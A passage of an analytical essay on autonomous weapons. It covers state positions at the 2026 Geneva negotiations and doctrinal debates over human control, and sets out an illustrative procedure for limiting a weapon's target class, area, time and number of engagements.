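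France also pointed out that the adopted text does not restrict a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, a gap that affects every limit on area and time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026) had recommended keeping a guarantee that only a human can change them. Without such a rule, a drone that finds nothing in its assigned box could widen the search beyond the limit its commander set. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that systems may still perform autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorized.

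Delegates also disagreed about whether the draft's practical measures, which included limits on types of target, area and time, were duties or suggestions. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted each state to choose according to its circumstances. Bangladesh warned that words such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross answered that the text set no maximum area or time and required only that users be *able* to take some of the measures, so making them optional as well would leave them meaningless.

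The United Nations transcript shows that armies would have had plenty of freedom even under the Red Cross's reading. The nine-hour search of 400 square km that satisfies the American directive could also be allowed under it, as long as the weapon let its commander set a smaller area and a shorter time, and the attack met the other rules.

### Russia, the United States and the states that want a treaty

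Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia is partly right if existing law is applied honestly, since attacking a civilian petrol station is already unlawful. But where the law leaves room for interpretation, Russia's proposal would let each state judge its own weapons.

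The United States has also opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. At the same meeting, its delegate praised the agreed description and the paragraphs on human judgment, but said experts needed more time to work out how the law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegation proposed a multi-year mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. The exchanges could be useful if the Pentagon described what its reviewers had accepted or refused.

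Austria, which wants a treaty, fears that without one each country will interpret the law in its own way. Its delegate argued that another round of discussion would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. South Africa said that after more than a decade the conference should give the group a clear mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that states should act before armies use such weapons routinely.

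A treaty could also make violations easier to prove. Under existing law, an investigator who finds that a drone's software lists propane tanks as targets still has to consider whether the army used a particular propane tank. If a treaty allowed only objects that are military by nature as targets, the list itself would be evidence of a violation. This works only if someone recovers the software in a readable state, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia.

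Several states stood between these positions. India wanted the group to continue its deliberations and warned against rules that would stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research. France favoured a mandate to negotiate but would accept whatever could win consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Such commitments could suit limits that vary with the surroundings. For example, states might bind themselves not to target people and agree on guidance for area and duration that they could revise more easily.

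### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, about 55% of its membership. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty during the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. These majorities could not decide the matter, because the conference also works by consensus.

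The conference agreed early on 21 November to give the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, they are to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. It could become a binding protocol to the convention, but states have not committed to that. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

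Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Both reactions are reasonable. The group's earlier mandate was to formulate elements, while the new one is to elaborate an instrument, so its members will have to turn general phrases into provisions. But the states that cut predictability from the text in September will take part in the talks, and each can withhold its consent again in 2028.

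Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. That treaty could contain the Red Cross's two bans and its limits on targets, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States could stay out. India and South Africa warned against splitting the talks partly for that reason. If some allies joined and others didn't, their commanders could be under different rules in the same operation, with one allowed to send a searching drone into an area where another is not.

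## How doctrine could set the balance

The experts in Geneva will not recommend a legal form for common rules before 2028, so for now each armed force has to decide how much autonomy to give a weapon. It does this mostly through doctrine, the principles and procedures that commanders learn and follow. Doctrine has to take a position on the dispute in the American, British and Red Cross texts over whether a commander's understanding before launch, together with limits on the weapon, can replace a person's understanding at the moment of engagement.

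### The case for deciding before launch

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that doctrine can set this balance. He proposes seven principles for the Pentagon. Under them, once a person has started a sequence of actions intended to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further oversight. The attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. But whoever authorizes the attack must know enough about the weapon's expected performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

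Work's best example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions, called skeets, over a group of vehicles. Each skeet finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself within seconds. Keeping a person in the loop would take 40 operators, each watching one skeet. Work also warns that a blanket rule of live supervision could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons, which nobody has had to supervise this way.

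Miller, a US Army lawyer, reaches a similar position from the law on commanders. In *Command Responsibility*, he points out that commanders answer for a whole operation without controlling each shot. He would therefore require that they can understand what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

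Wood (2026) makes the philosophical version of the argument with a thermostat. Someone who sets the temperature in the morning controls the heating without watching it, and Wood thinks a weapon that works within preset limits can extend its user's will in the same way. He then imagines that the thermostat makes the room too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. In Wood's view, the owner still controlled the thermostat and was at fault for forgetting the visitor. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it gives a commander little reassurance, because the colleague may still fall ill. Likewise, a commander can control a weapon in Wood's sense without knowing that a family has moved in next to the target.

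### The case for a live look

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how, on 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E steered a weapon towards coordinates where headquarters had reported a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. Limiting where or how long the weapon could operate would not have protected the church, because the weapon was where its planners had sent it.

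Situations also change after a commander has understood them correctly. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch proposal that commanders could exercise control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may work for known military targets that planners can map. They reject it for targets that appear during the mission and for places with civilians, because a state can't fulfil its duty of care to those civilians once nobody can influence the weapon. They worry most about loitering weapons. A person at headquarters can be sure that a busy district will change over the next few hours, but can't know how.

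People watching a target live can also misidentify it. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties attributed to US forces, and people had made most of the mistakes. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, describes a 2014 proposal by campaigners that commanders should have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change. He quotes the reply that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. The reply shows that the demand is too broad as a rule for all weapons, but it doesn't settle the matter for weapons that search for their own targets, which a catapult doesn't do.

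### Where each side is right

Work describes two American weapons that show how the acceptable level of autonomy depends on the risk of hitting the wrong thing. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it heard a Soviet submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles (160 square km) for hidden missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

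The CAPTOR mine could wait far longer than LOCAAS could fly, but it was the safer weapon because almost nothing that mattered could change around it. What the navy knew when it laid the mine stayed true. On land, vehicles and people move into a search area all the time. Work's principles allow for this by requiring sufficient information, but they don't specify how quickly that information goes out of date, so they are too permissive for weapons used in a town.

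Amoroso and Tamburrini err in the other direction. They consider meaningful human control incompatible with any weapon that attacks without further human involvement once activated, which would exclude CAPTOR too. Underwater, that rule would remove a useful defence and protect hardly any civilians.

Scharre separates three jobs a person can do in an attack: guiding the weapon, judging whether the attack is justified, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Software can now do much of the guiding, and a commander can do much of the judging before launch if the surroundings are stable. But nobody can step in before something goes wrong, and the nearest substitute is a limit that makes the weapon stop by itself.

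CNA (2018), an American research organisation, would avoid part of the dispute by judging arrangements on how well they prevent inadvertent engagements. That is the right comparison, but it is hard to make for rare mistakes. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters without an error. Scharre notes that Patriot had millions of potential encounters with friendly forces, so even that error rate could mean hundreds of mistakes in a major campaign. Commanders therefore still need limits to guard against failures that tests have missed.

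### Measures that commanders already use

Armed forces already grant and withdraw the freedom to fire by degrees. The U.S. Air Force lists three tools for this in air defence: warning conditions, weapons control statuses, and fire control orders, such as the order to cease fire. The officer responsible for air defence can delegate authority over all three to the tactical level. Weapons control statuses could govern software as well as crews.

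| Weapons control status | What a crew may fire at | What an autonomous mode could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Track and warn, and fire only when a person orders it |
| Tight | Only objects identified as hostile | Fire at a narrow target class, such as ballistic missiles |
| Free | Anything not identified as friendly | Fire at anything in the sector that gives no friendly signal |

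Giving software "free" status is dangerous because a friendly aircraft's identification signal can fail, as the Tornado's did in 2003. "Tight" status would not have saved that aircraft either, because Patriot had classified it as a hostile missile. Under either status, an autonomous mode must also keep its fire away from friendly aircraft. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells near bases, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target.

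A kill box is a block of territory in which aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination for as long as it is open. It has edges, opening times and a commander who can close it, which makes it the closest existing model for controlling a weapon that searches for its own targets. But pilots in a kill box still have to identify each target and consider who is near it. A commander who opens the same box to autonomous drones has to do that work in advance for every place inside it, so the box usually has to be much smaller.

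No-strike lists name places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Designers can load the list into a weapon and program it not to attack any target within a set distance of a listed place. This protects only places that are recorded correctly, and in Minab, American records reportedly still showed the school as part of a naval base.

Before a planned strike, staff estimate collateral damage from the weapon, the aim point and the buildings around it. If they expect too much harm to civilians, the decision goes to a more senior commander. A searching weapon has no aim point yet, so staff should base the estimate on the place in the search area where striking a valid target would harm the most civilians. Suppose a missile launcher could be in any of 12 places, 11 with no civilians nearby and one beside flats where a strike would probably kill six people.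 The average is half a death per strike, which seems tolerable despite the danger at the flats. The commander can exclude that place from the search area or ask for higher approval.

Rules of engagement often let troops respond to a hostile act, such as an incoming missile, or to hostile intent, such as a boat approaching in a threatening way. Recognizing intent requires a judgment about people, so the rules could limit an automatic mode to responding to hostile acts.

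Mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, suits the officer who operates a weapon better than the weapon itself. A brigade commander could set the highest degree of autonomy allowed in an area and explain its purpose to subordinates, while the weapon would receive only the limits. A company commander who saw families returning could then choose a lower degree without asking.

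### How often a mistake can repeat

Those measures limit where a weapon can make a mistake, but not how many times it can repeat the mistake. Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. That harm grows with the weapon's destructive power, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, and with the time between the failure and the correction.

Suppose a supervised weapon engages a target every 10 seconds and a fault makes it pick the wrong ones. Its operator needs 60 seconds to notice the fault and another 20 seconds to stop the weapon.

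wrong engagements = (time to notice + time to stop) ÷ time between engagements = (60 + 20) ÷ 10 = 8

The weapon makes eight wrong engagements unless it runs out of ammunition or targets, or a limit intervenes.

| Change to the example | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The operator notices after 20 seconds | 4 |
| The weapon must stop after three engagements | 3 |
| Four weapons with the same fault, no limit | 32 |
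| Four weapons, limit of three each | 12 |
| Four weapons sharing one limit of three | 3 |
| Link lost, 20 rounds aboard | 20 |

Scharre stresses the risk in the rows with four weapons, because identical weapons probably share a software fault. A limit on each weapon controls much less than a limit on the whole group.

When a weapon reaches its engagement limit, the pause has to be long enough for the operator to notice an error. If that takes 60 seconds and the operator renews permission after five, the weapon resumes before they are likely to notice the error. A weapon that makes an engagement every 10 seconds and pauses for 60 seconds after every three averages two a minute instead of six. That reduction is acceptable against parked lorries but could be fatal against a missile salvo.

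### A decision procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis, not any armed force's official doctrine. It borrows Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of rules that match the type of control to the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. It also uses Cook's three-factor test: how long the weapon may act after a person's last chance to redirect it, over what area, and how well it identifies targets. A weapon that scores poorly on one or two factors must score highly on the rest.

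1. Name the operational need and put a number on it. "The enemy is fast" would justify almost anything, while "the missile leaves the crew 12 seconds" justifies automatic fire at that kind of missile.
2. Find which part of the commander's understanding the need removes, such as who is near the target or where friendly forces are.
3. Try means that keep that understanding. Scharre notes that jamming is rarely total, and that a short-range, jam-resistant link could let someone in a nearby vehicle approve targets. Another drone can watch the area, and a better-trained crew may cope with less automation.
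4. If the need remains, cap the target class, area, time and number of engagements, with the number shared among all weapons that run the same software.
5. Fix what the weapon does when it loses its link. In Scharre's terms, a "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets too.
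6. State who may raise the degree of autonomy, for how long, and what lowers it again.

Only a named officer who knows where friendly forces and civilians are should be able to raise a weapon's autonomy, and the permission should expire automatically. Otherwise an emergency measure can become routine, as Patriot's automatic mode did for American crews between 1991 and 2003. Lowering autonomy should be easier. Any soldier who sees civilians or friendly troops enter the area should be able to do it, and a single engagement that nobody can explain should also be reason enough.

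Before a war starts, the authority should be held at a much higher level. Scharre warns that an armed autonomous drone on patrol in a crisis could attack something that would be a legitimate target in war, even though its government did not want to fight. Its commander would in effect have delegated the decision to start hostilities to the drone.

### One mission at sea and one in a town

Suppose a patrol aircraft sights four enemy missile boats 100 km from a naval task group and then has to withdraw. Ten minutes later the group launches drones, which take 20 minutes to arrive. By then the boats, moving at 40 km per hour, could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square km. The enemy is also jamming radio links near the boats.

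The drones have to reach their targets without a communications link, so the commander may not know which ship a drone has found. The commander first sends one drone ahead to relay pictures. If the relay works, an operator designates each boat and the group needs no further autonomy. If it fails, the other drones are allowed to search a box of 20 by 30 km along the boats' likely course and away from the shipping lane. With one other ship for every 1,000 square km, the box holds 0.6 of them on average, and a drone would attack such a ship only if the ship was transmitting with the same type of military radar as the boats. The staff therefore check for allied and neutral warships with that radar.

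This caution limits the box to just under half the circle, so if the boats turned at random, the drones would miss any given boat about half the time.

Suppose an infantry company holds the edge of a town where several hundred residents remain. Enemy armoured vehicles are hiding between the houses, and jamming cuts off a drone's video for the last 18 seconds of its flight. A fibre-optic drone would avoid the problem. Without one, last-stage guidance is enough. The pilot picks a field beforehand, much as the weapons officer did over Kosovo, and the drone crashes there if the software loses track of the vehicle.

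The company commander may want a drone that searches the streets for more vehicles, but the procedure gives nobody in the company authority to allow this. Suppose one square km holds 100 civilian vehicles and three enemy ones, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for an armoured one. It would then pick two civilian vehicles along with the three enemy ones. Even if the software were ten times as accurate, about one in 16 of the vehicles it picked would be civilian.

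The same company can allow far more autonomy when dozens of enemy drones attack it at once, as Ukraine does with its automatic interceptors. The commander clears friendly drones from the airspace and lets the interceptors fire automatically. Debris can still fall on houses, so automatic fire stops when the raid ends.

| | Drones against boats | Drones against vehicles in the town | Interceptors over the town |
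|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ships with the boats' radar and size | One vehicle the pilot has chosen | Small incoming drones |
| Area | 600 square km | 50 metres around the vehicle | The air over the company |
| Time | 20 minutes of search | About 20 seconds | Ten minutes, renewable |
| Number | Four | One | The company's interceptors |
| If the link fails | Search the box, then dive into the sea | Continue, or crash in the field if the vehicle is lost | Stop firing |
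| Who may raise autonomy | Task group commander, for one launch | Nobody in the company | Company commander |

The mission at sea is the most worrying of the three, because a commander who learns too late that a neutral frigate has entered the box may be unable to call the drones back. A simple abort signal, broadcast on several frequencies, might get through the jamming. A commander who isn't willing to rely on that can only choose not to launch. The numbers in all three columns are illustrative, and a force would also need formal approval to use the weapon in the chosen mode.

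### If the enemy does not wait

Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, would probably object that an enemy has no such table. His *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes a race for "decision superiority" in which "opting out" is unrealistic. The side that finds and strikes targets faster can accomplish its mission sooner, and he doubts that Russia or China will follow the law of war. Limits and approvals would then mainly slow down the side that respects them.

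Staff do most of the procedure before the fight, when they choose the boxes, times and authorities. During the fight, one order switches the interceptors to automatic. Approval also adds relatively little delay where the weapon is slow. The drones arrive half an hour after the boats were last sighted, so an operator who takes 30 seconds to confirm a target adds less than 2% to that delay.

Deptula has a stronger case about the limits themselves, because an enemy can learn them. A crew that knows the drones search for 20 minutes can keep its radar off until the search ends, and a launcher beside a hospital is safe from a weapon that must stay away from hospitals. Commanders can keep the search times secret and vary them. Launchers beside hospitals are a harder problem, but an old one, and Deptula has dealt with something similar. When he commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi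 forces placed air defences near protected sites. To keep protecting the sites, he had aircraft attack the defences with bombs that contained no explosive.

He also notes that because uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, a force can take all the time it needs to be sure before it attacks.

The objection is strongest when two large groups of autonomous weapons fight each other. A side that pauses after every three engagements could lose while its operators are still assessing the situation, so under the procedure, its commander would raise the limit. An enemy that never pauses risks a software fault turning its weapons on its own troops. Scharre compares the danger with the stock market, where exchanges halt trading if automated sales push prices down too fast. War has no equivalent of the exchange, so each side has to build in its own halts.

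Commanders under pressure may come to describe every fight as one that justifies loosening the limits on autonomy. Exercises could show how often they would be right. Two units would fight the same battle under jamming, one with the limits and one without. Umpires would count the enemy weapons each unit destroyed, its own losses, and the civilian and friendly vehicles it hit.
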